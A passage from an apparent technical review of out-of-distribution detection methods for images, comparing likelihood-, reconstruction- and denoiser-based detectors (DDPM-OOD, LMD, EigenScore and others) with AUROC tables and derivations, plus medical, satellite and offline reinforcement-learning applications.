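$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The bound is loose for calibration sets of practical size. With a target of 5%, 5,000 images (the number held out from CIFAR-10's training set) and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows a false-alarm rate of 19.6%. Bringing the two extra terms down to one percentage point would take about a million images. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the targets, so the method does better in practice than the bound guarantees. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained flow, which would miss more OOD inputs but raise no more false alarms. It covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set. One could calibrate any other OOD score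 in a similar way.

SITN has a characteristic failure on images with large areas of constant colour, because the flow's U-Net doesn't turn those areas into noise. They remain visible as patches in the latent code, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flags them. This happens with CIFAR-10 photographs as well as house numbers, so SITN can classify an aeroplane against a plain sky as OOD. Part of its success on simple OOD images may come from the same flaw.

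### The repairs on one modern model

Bomatter and colleagues retested several of the older repairs on the same continuous flows, one for each training set, with four further flows per training set for WAIC. They used PNG for the complexity correction and the single-image form of typicality. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data and OOD data | Likelihood | WAIC | Complexity | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
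|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

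Every repair helps on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that prompted most of this work, but every older one does worse than plain likelihood on some other pair. The complexity correction performs very badly when the training data are faces, a case that Serrà and colleagues did not report. WAIC fails because the five flows disagreed about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching gives more consistent likelihoods than Glow did, which would mean that WAIC depended on the instability of the older models.

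Typicality and DoSE fall below chance on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The two datasets' likelihoods overlap, but CelebA's vary less, so a CelebA face tends to be closer to CIFAR-10's average than a CIFAR-10 image is. Both methods also flag CIFAR-10's simplest images as the most suspicious, because CIFAR-10 contains some of the highest likelihoods as well as some of the lowest.

SITN is the most consistent method in the table, but its score of 0.671 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is poor for telling faces from animals and vehicles. It averaged 0.85 over 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, snow and JPEG artefacts, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for likelihood. Its weakest results were on altered contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). The retest did not include background-model ratios or likelihood regret.

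### Likelihood on learned features

All these methods start from a model of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood is a sound score and that the problem lies in modelling pixels. Measured by pixel values, an image can be closer to an image of a different object in similar colours than to a shifted copy of itself. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that flows detect out-of-distribution data better when trained on features from another network.

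Ding and colleagues pass each image through a pretrained encoder $E$, which turns it into a feature vector $z = E(x)$, typically of 768 numbers. They train a small diffusion model on the feature vectors of ID images and use its differential equation to compute

$$S(x) = -\log p(E(x)) .$$

This method does not correct the likelihood. Working with feature vectors also makes it fast. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and scoring ran at 1,500 images per second once the features were available.

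The tests used ImageNet as ID data and four OOD collections: two of varied photographs, one of textures and one of plants and animals. With a vision transformer trained to classify images as the encoder, the average AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the next best method that used no ID labels. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class raised the average to 0.964, just above the 0.962 of ViM, a strong detector that combines a classifier's features and outputs.

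The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. Three encoders trained without labels gave these average AUROCs, where "nearest neighbours" means the distance from an input's feature vector to similar ones in the training set, and "residual" means the part of the vector outside the main directions of variation in the training features:

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
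|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

Switching the encoder from MAE to DINOv2 raises the likelihood's AUROC by 0.29, while the three scores never differ by more than 0.03 on the same encoder. On the plants and animals, likelihood scored 0.414 with MAE, which is below chance, and 0.993 with DINOv2. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore get high likelihood in a feature space too. The choice of encoder also mattered for medical images. When Ding and colleagues trained on tissue without tumours and treated tumours as OOD, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder pretrained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which had learned from everyday photographs.

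With features from a good encoder, DINOv2, diffusion models that fitted held-out ID data better also detected OOD data better, unlike the pair of Glows, where the worse density model was the better detector. Likelihood did less well on features from convolutional networks. On features from one of these, BiT, it averaged 0.817, compared with 0.852 for nearest neighbours and 0.909 for ViM. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' longer feature vectors, with 2,048 numbers or more, are harder to model.

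Le Lan and Dinh's objection that a density depends on the coordinates still applies, and choosing an encoder means choosing coordinates in which distance reflects meaning. The encoder also brings in knowledge from outside the ID data. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. The supervised encoders were trained on ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 categories go far beyond the 1,000 that count as ID, so their training data probably included labelled examples of many things that the test counts as OOD.

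## Scoring an input by how well it is reconstructed

Reconstruction-based detectors score an input by how badly a model reproduces it, without using a probability density. A model that could copy any input would be useless for this, so the input must pass through a bottleneck that cannot carry all of its information. The model must fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

### Autoencoders and the narrow code

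In an autoencoder, the bottleneck is the short latent code. Suppose the training data are points near the origin, scattered closely around the line $y = x$, and a linear autoencoder has a code of one number. Training finds the direction in which the data vary most. The encoder then records a point's position along the line, and the decoder puts the point back on the line:

$$(x, y) \ \mapsto\ \left(\tfrac{x+y}{2},\ \tfrac{x+y}{2}\right), \qquad \text{squared error} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2 .$$

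The point $(1, -1)$ is reconstructed as $(0, 0)$, with a squared error of 2, so the detector can flag it. The point $(100, 100)$ is reconstructed with zero error, although it is far from all the training data. It therefore scores as more familiar than a training point slightly off the line, such as $(0.6, 0.4)$, which has an error of 0.02.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers perfectly reproduces some points arbitrarily far from every training example. The autoencoder projects every input onto the $d$-dimensional plane that best fits the training data. The reconstruction error measures only the distance from this plane, which extends infinitely beyond the training data.

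Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many behave linearly outside the training data. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network reduces to a linear map. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and found a region of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the area where the training points lay. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoided this problem. With two clusters of training data, however, a sigmoid autoencoder had suspiciously low errors in a band between them.

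Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same fault in images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code to reproduce MNIST's fours, fives and sevens. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder, and looked for low errors away from the training codes. One image they found shared features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. When they trained an autoencoder on zeros and ones, a similar search found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the training images all had errors of at least 1.61.

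These images were built to fool the detector. The fault did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point, and it could vanish in one pass through the training data and return in the next. An autoencoder that has passed every available test may therefore still have such a region, and Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on a detector.

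An autoencoder can also fail to detect ordinary images as out-of-distribution. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.032 for an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.994 with the datasets swapped. Likelihood has the same asymmetry. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce varied photographs can reproduce smoother, simpler images with even less error.

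Changing the size of the bottleneck does not solve the problem. A network with too small a code reconstructs even ID images poorly, and one with too large a code can copy any input. When Graham and colleagues shrank their autoencoder's code by adding a layer, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.750 to 0.951, but for CIFAR-10 against CelebA it fell from 0.753 to 0.664. Choosing the better size would require OOD examples.

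Another fix adds the distance between an input's code and the training data's codes to the reconstruction error. This would detect the point $(100, 100)$, whose code is about 141 while the training codes are near zero. But it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN only to 0.045. A memory-augmented autoencoder, which must build its output from a limited set of stored codes, scored 0.042.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

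A diffusion model can reconstruct an image after noise has destroyed part of it. A little noise removes only fine detail, while more noise also removes larger features. At full noise nothing of the input remains, and the model generates a new image from its training distribution. The amount of noise therefore acts as a bottleneck, which the user can set to any size at test time with a single trained model.

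The method of Graham and colleagues, known as DDPM-OOD after the denoising diffusion probabilistic model it uses, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on ID images, with a noise scale of 1,000 steps.
2. Add noise to the test image at $N = 100$ levels, spaced evenly from almost none to full noise.
3. From each noisy version, remove the noise in several steps to get a reconstruction $\hat x_t$.
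4. Compare each reconstruction with the original image in two ways. One is the mean squared error between pixels. The other is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the two images' features in a pretrained image classifier and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.
5. Standardise each of the 200 distances, using its mean $\mu_{m,t}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{m,t}$ on held-out ID images.
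6. Average the results:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{t} \sum_{m} \frac{d_m(x, \hat x_t) - \mu_{m,t}}{\sigma_{m,t}} ,$$

where $m$ runs over the two distances.

Standardising the error at each noise level keeps the noisiest levels from dominating the score. Suppose ID images have an average error of 2 at a low noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average error of 100 at a high level, with a standard deviation of 20. A test image with errors of 4 and 96 has a raw total of 100, slightly below the ID average of 102, so it looks familiar. Its standardised errors are 4 and −0.2, which average 1.9, well above the ID average of 0, so it now looks unusual.

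Graham and colleagues tested DDPM-OOD on 15 pairs of datasets. FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN each served as ID data, and the OOD data included mirrored and upside-down copies of the ID images. They compared it with four scores computed from Glow and four other reconstruction methods. One of these was a diffusion model that used a single noise level, step 250 of 1,000, and squared error alone. These are some of the AUROCs:

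| Training data and OOD data | Glow: likelihood | Glow: DoSE | Autoencoder | Diffusion, one level | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.085 | 0.981 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.974 |
| FashionMNIST, upside down | 0.555 | 0.671 | 0.590 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.061 | 0.964 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.674 | 0.849 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.990 |
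| CelebA, SVHN | 0.059 | 0.994 | 0.027 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.990 |

DDPM-OOD beat DoSE, the best of the Glow scores, on 13 of the 15 pairs. It had no inverted orderings, but it separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA less well than a plain autoencoder did. On mirrored photographs from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, every method scored about 0.5, which is reasonable because a mirrored face or car is as plausible as the original.

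### One noise level is not enough

The single-level results in the table depend on the level chosen. When Graham and colleagues moved it from step 250 to step 500, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.378 to 0.510, but it fell from 0.918 to 0.815 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.904 to 0.748 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

When a model was trained on SVHN, its reconstructions of house numbers stayed recognisable until about step 500 or 600. Images from other datasets began to change after step 100 and bore almost no resemblance to the originals by step 400. After about step 700, the model mostly generated new house numbers whatever the input. The useful range of steps for these 32 by 32 images therefore lies in the middle, but it shifts with the data, and larger images probably need more noise before their content disappears.

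Some types of OOD image can be detected only at high noise and others only at low noise. When DDPM-OOD used just the lowest fifth of the noise scale, its AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.697 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.685 to 0.456 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but rose from 0.582 to 0.627 for upside-down house numbers. Using too few levels across the whole scale also lowered AUROC. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it was 0.390 with two levels, 0.822 with four and 0.954 with thirteen. Averaging over all the levels includes some that don't help, but it avoids having to know in advance which ones do.

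Part of DDPM-OOD's advantage over the single-level method comes from its different distances rather than its larger number of levels. With all 100 levels but only the squared error, DDPM-OOD scored 0.402 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, barely better than the single-level method. With only LPIPS it scored 0.985, so the perceptual distance accounts for nearly all of the gain on this pair. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the squared error was the more useful distance, scoring 0.703 compared with 0.505 for LPIPS. Averaging the two was nearly always better than using either alone.

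A plain average of the 200 distances also worked better than more elaborate ways of combining them. Graham and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data, and a mixture of Gaussians. On upside-down clothing, these scored 0.825 and 0.823, while the average scored 0.886. They suspected that both methods had overfitted to noise in the distances.

### Masking and inpainting

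*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) removes information by masking parts of the image instead of adding noise, then has a diffusion model fill the gaps. The method, called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), assumes that in-distribution images lie near a surface in the space of all images. Masking lifts an image off its surface, and the model moves it towards the surface it learned in training. If the model was trained on faces, a face should land close to where it started, while a fire hydrant should land somewhere else.

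LMD scores an image in four steps:

1. Divide the image into an 8 by 8 grid and mask every other patch, like the black squares of a chessboard.
2. Fill the masked patches with a diffusion model trained on ID images.
3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the original and the completed image.
4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the masked and visible patches each time, and take the median distance as the OOD score.

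The filling needs no special training. The model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, as it would to generate a new image. After every step, LMD overwrites the visible patches with the original image, noised to the current level:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1} + (1 - M) \odot \tilde x_{t-1} .$$

Here $M$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for masked ones, $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the noised original, and $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the model's partly denoised image. The visible patches therefore guide how the model fills in the masked ones. Swapping the visible and masked patches between attempts ensures that any detail that marks the image as unfamiliar is masked at least once. The median limits the effect of attempts in which the model happens to fill in a familiar image badly or an unfamiliar one well.

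Liu and colleagues tested LMD on 12 pairs of datasets, six among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and six among MNIST, FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. LMD's AUROC averaged 0.907, compared with 0.833 for the complexity correction applied to the diffusion model's likelihood and 0.651 for an autoencoder. LMD scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the autoencoder scored 0.025, and 0.978 on KMNIST against MNIST, where the autoencoder scored 0.102.

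LMD was weaker on near-OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it scored 0.607, while a distance in the feature space of a pretrained network scored 0.806. LMD also did worse than plain likelihood with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, a direction that is easy for other methods. It scored 0.876 there, and plain likelihood scored 0.970.

The mask must hide enough of the image to make reconstruction hard, but not so much that it becomes impossible. With MNIST as ID data and KMNIST as OOD data, a single square over the middle quarter of the image gave an AUROC of only 0.479 because it removed most of the digit. An 8 by 8 chessboard gave 0.984, and a finer 16 by 16 chessboard gave 0.997. Larger gaps work for faces because their structure is so regular. In a test on 256 by 256 images, the model was trained on faces, and ImageNet photographs were the OOD data. The 8 by 8 chessboard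 reached 0.991 from a single attempt, and a coarser 4 by 4 chessboard and a central square both did slightly better. That test used only 100 images from each dataset.

The choice of distance made a far greater difference. Liu and colleagues compared four, including SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and the distance between features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels:

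| Training data and OOD data | Mean squared error | SSIM | LPIPS | SimCLRv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| KMNIST, MNIST | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.920 |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 filled the gaps in images of house numbers with obvious visual noise, but its squared error was usually smaller than on CIFAR-10's own photographs, which are harder to fill in exactly.

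Liu and colleagues also replaced masking with noise at step 500 of 1,000, keeping LPIPS and the ten attempts. This scored 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the single-level method tested by Graham and colleagues scored 0.510 at the same step with squared error. The models and the number of attempts differ, but both studies suggest that using a perceptual distance matters more on this pair than how the image is damaged. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, masking was clearly better, scoring 0.992 compared with 0.941 for noise.

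LPIPS and SimCLRv2 rely on networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. Although the diffusion model is trained only on ID images, the detector as a whole uses information from outside the ID data, as do detectors that compute likelihood on pretrained features.

### Reconstructing features

If the useful distance is between features, a detector can reconstruct the features instead of the pixels. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) takes features from five stages of EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Early stages respond to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. The method averages each stage's features over the image, standardises them and joins them into a vector of 720 numbers. A small diffusion network learns to denoise these vectors for ID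 images. At test time, the detector adds noise to an image's vector, removes it with the network, and compares the result with the original at each stage. The OOD score is minus the average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

The method averaged an AUROC of 0.997 over seven OOD datasets with CIFAR-10 as ID data. DDPM-OOD averaged 0.782 in the same comparison and scored only 0.359 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. An autoencoder trained on the same EfficientNet features averaged 0.812, so the gain does not come from the features alone. The method worked best with a small amount of noise, about 3 to 10 steps out of 100, because the network restored every vector well after a single step and none after many more.

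The seven datasets contained scenes, house numbers, clothing and handwritten or printed characters, all of which are far-OOD for CIFAR-10. The result therefore does not show how well the method would tell one kind of animal from another. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the encoder.

### Medical scans

Reconstruction is attractive for hospitals, which have many unlabelled scans and need to catch faulty ones. In their first paper, Graham and colleagues used MedNIST, which contains six kinds of small medical image, such as hand X-rays and head CTs. They trained a model on each kind and treated the other five as OOD. DDPM-OOD never scored below 0.993, while DoSE fell to 0.765 when trained on chest X-rays. However, telling a chest from a hand is easy, and a scanner is more likely to produce a damaged image of the right body part than an image of the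 wrong one.

Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) included such damage in their next study, *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, which used three-dimensional head CTs. These scans are too large for an ordinary diffusion model, so the team first trained a network to compress and restore them, then trained a diffusion model on the compressed versions. The detector adds noise to a compressed scan at 50 levels, denoises it, restores it to full size and compares it with the original. The training and validation data were 683 head CTs, and the ID test data were 47 from a separate collection.

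With the strongest compression, the method scored 1.000 against all ten kinds of scan that were not head CTs. It also perfectly detected most kinds of corrupted head CTs, including those that were upside down or missing slices from the middle. It did poorly on very faint noise (0.545) and on scans with left and right swapped (0.586). Heads are nearly symmetrical, so a swapped scan looks normal, but the swap could make an injury appear on the wrong side.

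With weaker compression, the detector failed on two kinds of very dark scan. The AUROC was 0.003 for head CTs dimmed to 1% of their brightness and 0.035 for MRI scans of the hippocampus. Graham and colleagues suggest that a given amount of noise hides less of a larger compressed scan, so the model could reconstruct these dark scans accurately at many noise levels.

Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2023), in *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapted DDPM-OOD for a competition on brain MRI and abdominal CT. They had to choose one noise level, because low noise left abnormalities intact and high noise also distorted healthy tissue. At step 200 of 1,000, their detector easily found blurred scans and scans with uneven brightness, and it correctly accepted nearly all normal scans. It often missed scans with warped anatomy, swapped blocks of tissue or blacked-out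 slices. They attributed these misses to the model's lack of anatomical awareness and recommended three-dimensional models, since theirs processed each scan slice by slice.

Both studies created their OOD scans artificially, by damaging normal scans or using scans of other body parts, so real disease may be harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) states that reconstruction methods often fail on medical images because the models can reproduce abnormal scans faithfully. Javid and colleagues attribute such failures to some OOD inputs being easier to denoise than ID ones.

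### Satellite images

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, looked for clouds and floods in satellite images. For clouds, they used a diffusion model trained only on clear images and counted an image as OOD if clouds covered more than 10% of it. The squared error after denoising gave an AUROC of 0.851, lower than the 0.883 from the image's average brightness, which needs no model. But the diffusion score had a lower FPR95, at 29.1% compared with 41.6%.

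Floods were a better test because brightness alone does not reveal them. Le Bellier and Audebert trained models on images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. Besides ordinary denoising, they proposed a score called ODEED that adds no random noise. It follows the diffusion model's differential equation part of the way from the image to noise and back, then compares the result with the original. An exact solution would recover every image, familiar or not, so the error comes from the solver, which took at most 20 steps and could not follow the path exactly.

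| Task | Distance | ODEED, Germany | ODEED, Louisiana | Autoencoder, Germany | Autoencoder, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the flood | LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.211 | 0.275 |
| Before or after the flood | Squared error | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.284 | 0.263 |
| Visible flooding or none | LPIPS | 0.753 | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.695 |
| Visible flooding or none | Squared error | 0.836 | 0.869 | 0.579 | 0.685 |

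LPIPS was better at distinguishing images taken before the flood from those taken after it, while squared error was better at finding visible flooding. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that the before and after images differ in overall appearance, whereas flood water changes only part of a scene. If so, differences other than water may account for some of the 0.945. The best noise level also varied with the task and the distance, so they tuned it on validation data. Someone who did not know what kind of change to expect could not choose these settings so well.

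ODEED was poor at detecting a change of region. With LPIPS, the German model scored 0.543 and the Louisiana model 0.683 at flagging images from the other region. Ordinary one-step denoising reached 0.863 and 0.821, using the better distance for each model. The German ODEED model could still detect the Louisiana flood, with an AUROC of 0.946. This transfer between regions is useful for finding floods, but it also makes ODEED poor at detecting a change of region. The German model's errors were higher on all Louisiana images, so it would have needed a new threshold there.

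### Actions in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. It estimates the long-term value of each action, and these estimates can be far too high for actions that are not in the record, which leads the program to choose them. Many methods therefore penalise unfamiliar actions, which requires a way to recognise them.

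Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use reconstruction error for this in a method called DOSER. A diffusion model learns which actions $a$ the record contains for a given state $s$. To score a proposed action, DOSER adds noise at a randomly chosen level $\sigma$ and has the denoiser $D$ estimate the original in a single step:

$$S(s, a) = \lVert a - D(a + \sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma,\ s) \rVert .$$

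The action counts as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores in the record. An action here is a short list of numbers, such as the torques on a simulated robot's joints, so the detector does not need a perceptual distance.

DOSER penalises some OOD actions and rewards others. Another network predicts the state that would follow the action, and a second diffusion model checks whether that state is also OOD. DOSER penalises the action if the predicted state is OOD or has a lower estimated value than the state that would follow the best in-distribution action. Otherwise the action gets a bonus, because it may be better than any recorded action.

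On nine simulated walking and running tasks, DOSER achieved an average score of 93.2, where 100 corresponds to an expert. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0 and the next 91.4. When Wang and colleagues penalised all OOD actions alike, instead of distinguishing good ones from bad, the average fell only to about 91.6. On every dataset they tested, their diffusion model separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than a detector based on the reconstruction error of a conditional VAE.

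The best threshold depended on how varied the record was. A low threshold, which flags more actions, worked best for a narrow record made largely of expert behaviour. A varied record needed a higher threshold so that DOSER would not penalise actions the record does contain. DOSER also relies on a network that predicts the next state to decide which unfamiliar actions are worth trying, and that network has to predict the results of actions unlike those it learned from.

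## Why denoisers also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, and what else they reveal

The denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns the mean of all the clean training inputs that could have produced a noisy one, each weighted by its probability. A low reconstruction error therefore shows only that an input is close to this mean and so is easy to denoise. The input may still look nothing like the training data. Javid and colleagues worked out when unfamiliar inputs have lower errors than familiar ones, and which other properties of the denoiser can still be used to tell them apart.

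### When the error gap inverts

Let $p$ be the ID distribution and $q$ the OOD distribution. Noise turns a clean input $X$ into $X_t = \alpha_t X + \beta_t \varepsilon$. The ideal ID denoiser $D_p(X_t)$ is the mean of $X$ given $X_t$ when clean inputs come from $p$. $D_q$ is the ideal denoiser for the OOD data, which a detector never has but the analysis needs. The gap in average error at noise level $t$ is

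$$\Delta(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\lVert X - D_p(X_t)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert X - D_p(X_t)\rVert^2 ,$$

and a reconstruction-based detector needs it to be positive. To split the gap, write the OOD residual $X - D_p$ as $(X - D_q) + (D_q - D_p)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $D_q$ is already the mean of $X$ given the noisy input. What remains is $\Delta(t) = B(t) + M(t)$, with

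$$B(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\lVert X - D_q(X_t)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert X - D_p(X_t)\rVert^2, \qquad M(t) = \mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_q(X_t) - D_p(X_t)\rVert^2 .$$

$B(t)$ compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the OOD data are easier. $M(t)$ measures how far the ID denoiser's outputs on OOD data are from those of the ideal OOD denoiser. It is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it equals $\beta_t^4/\alpha_t^2$ times the average squared difference between the gradients of the two noisy log densities. The ordering inverts exactly when $-B(t)$ exceeds $M(t)$.

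Reconstruction error also fails on the two Gaussians for which likelihood failed. In one dimension, suppose the ID data has standard deviation 1, the OOD data has the same mean and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The ID denoiser halves the noisy value, and its average squared error on ID data is 0.50. The OOD data's own denoiser would have an error of only 0.01, so $B$ is −0.49. The mismatch $M$ adds 0.24, so the ID denoiser's error on the OOD data is 0.25, half its error on ID data.

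Javid and colleagues estimated both terms for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where squared error alone gave AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122. They approximated the ideal denoisers with trained ones for all three datasets. SVHN was easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The sum of the two estimates was within 8.3% of the measured gap, so the decomposition accounts well for the failure.

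The entropy identity for likelihood has the same form, and its term for the simplicity of the OOD data can outweigh its penalty for misfit. But the decomposition applies only to squared error, not to perceptual distances such as LPIPS, which Graham and colleagues used to detect SVHN almost perfectly.

### Two planes and the points between them

In the Gaussian example, the OOD data are less spread out than the ID data. Javid and colleagues also constructed a case where both have the same spread along the data's own surface. ID points lie on two parallel planes, half on each, and OOD points lie on the plane midway between them. Positions along the planes follow the same distribution for both, so ID and OOD points differ only in height.

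Put the ID planes at heights 1 and −1 and the OOD plane at height 0, and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noisy height is $y$, the odds that the point came from the upper plane are $e^{2y/\sigma^2}$ to 1. The ideal estimate of the clean height, and the variance that remains around it, are

$$\hat h(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2), \qquad v(y) = 1 - \tanh^2(y/\sigma^2) .$$

With little noise, the estimate is close to 1 or −1. With heavy noise, either plane could have produced almost any noisy height, so the denoiser averages them and returns a height near 0. That is the wrong answer for every ID point and almost the right one for every OOD point. The averages over the noise are:

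| Noise $\sigma$ | Squared error, ID | Squared error, OOD | Variance, ID | Variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.069 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.174 | 0.796 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.056 | 0.941 | 0.944 |

The error ranks the points correctly at the lowest noise level but in reverse order at the other two. The variance is higher for OOD points at every level. Noisy OOD heights cluster around 0, where the two planes are equally plausible, while noisy ID heights more often fall where one plane is more likely. This ambiguity isn't visible in the denoiser's average answer, but it is in the variance around that answer. Javid and colleagues proved that, when averaged over all possible noise, the variance of every OOD point in this model is higher than that of every ID point, though the difference can be tiny, as it is at $\sigma = 4$.

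High variance is a sign of OOD data here because the OOD points lie between the ID groups. If the OOD plane were at height 5, the denoiser would place the OOD points on the upper ID plane. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the variance would be almost zero, well below the ID average, while the squared error would be about 16. A detector that flagged only high variance would miss these points, but reconstruction error would catch them.

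For real images, nobody can list the clean inputs that could lie behind a noisy one, but the denoiser's response to small changes gives their covariance. An identity that Koichi Miyasawa published in 1961 states that

$$\operatorname{Cov}_p[X \mid X_t = x_t] = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t} .$$

The left side is the posterior covariance, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the clean input in every direction. The matrix of derivatives on the right is the denoiser's Jacobian. In the two-plane example, the derivative of $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ is $v(y)/\sigma^2$, and multiplying it by $\sigma^2$ gives the variance $v(y)$. A small change in the noisy height changes each plane's probability, and therefore the estimate, most when the height is halfway between the planes.

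### Eigenvalues of the posterior covariance

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, built a detector on this identity. Computing the full Jacobian is costly, so EigenScore estimates only the directions of greatest uncertainty:

1. Add noise to the image at several levels.
2. Move the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction $v$ and compute $[D(x_t + cv) - D(x_t - cv)]/2c$, which approximates the Jacobian times $v$.
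3. Use the result as the next direction and repeat, keeping three directions at right angles to one another. They converge on the three leading eigenvectors, and the size of the response gives the eigenvalues.
4. Add up the three eigenvalues and repeat for 20 draws of noise.
5. Standardise the result at each noise level with ID statistics and sum over the levels.

The method treats a higher total as a sign that an input is OOD, so it assumes that uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs. Shoushtari and colleagues base this on the correct result that a denoiser made for one distribution does worse on a second distribution than the second's own denoiser. They infer that an ID denoiser has larger errors on OOD data than on ID data, which does not follow. In the Gaussian example, the ID denoiser's error on OOD data is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the OOD denoiser, but this is still lower than its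 error on ID data. The posterior variance in that example is also 0.5 for every input, so the eigenvalues would not help distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. Shoushtari later co-wrote *DUO* with Javid, and its decomposition allows for errors being lower on OOD data than on ID data.

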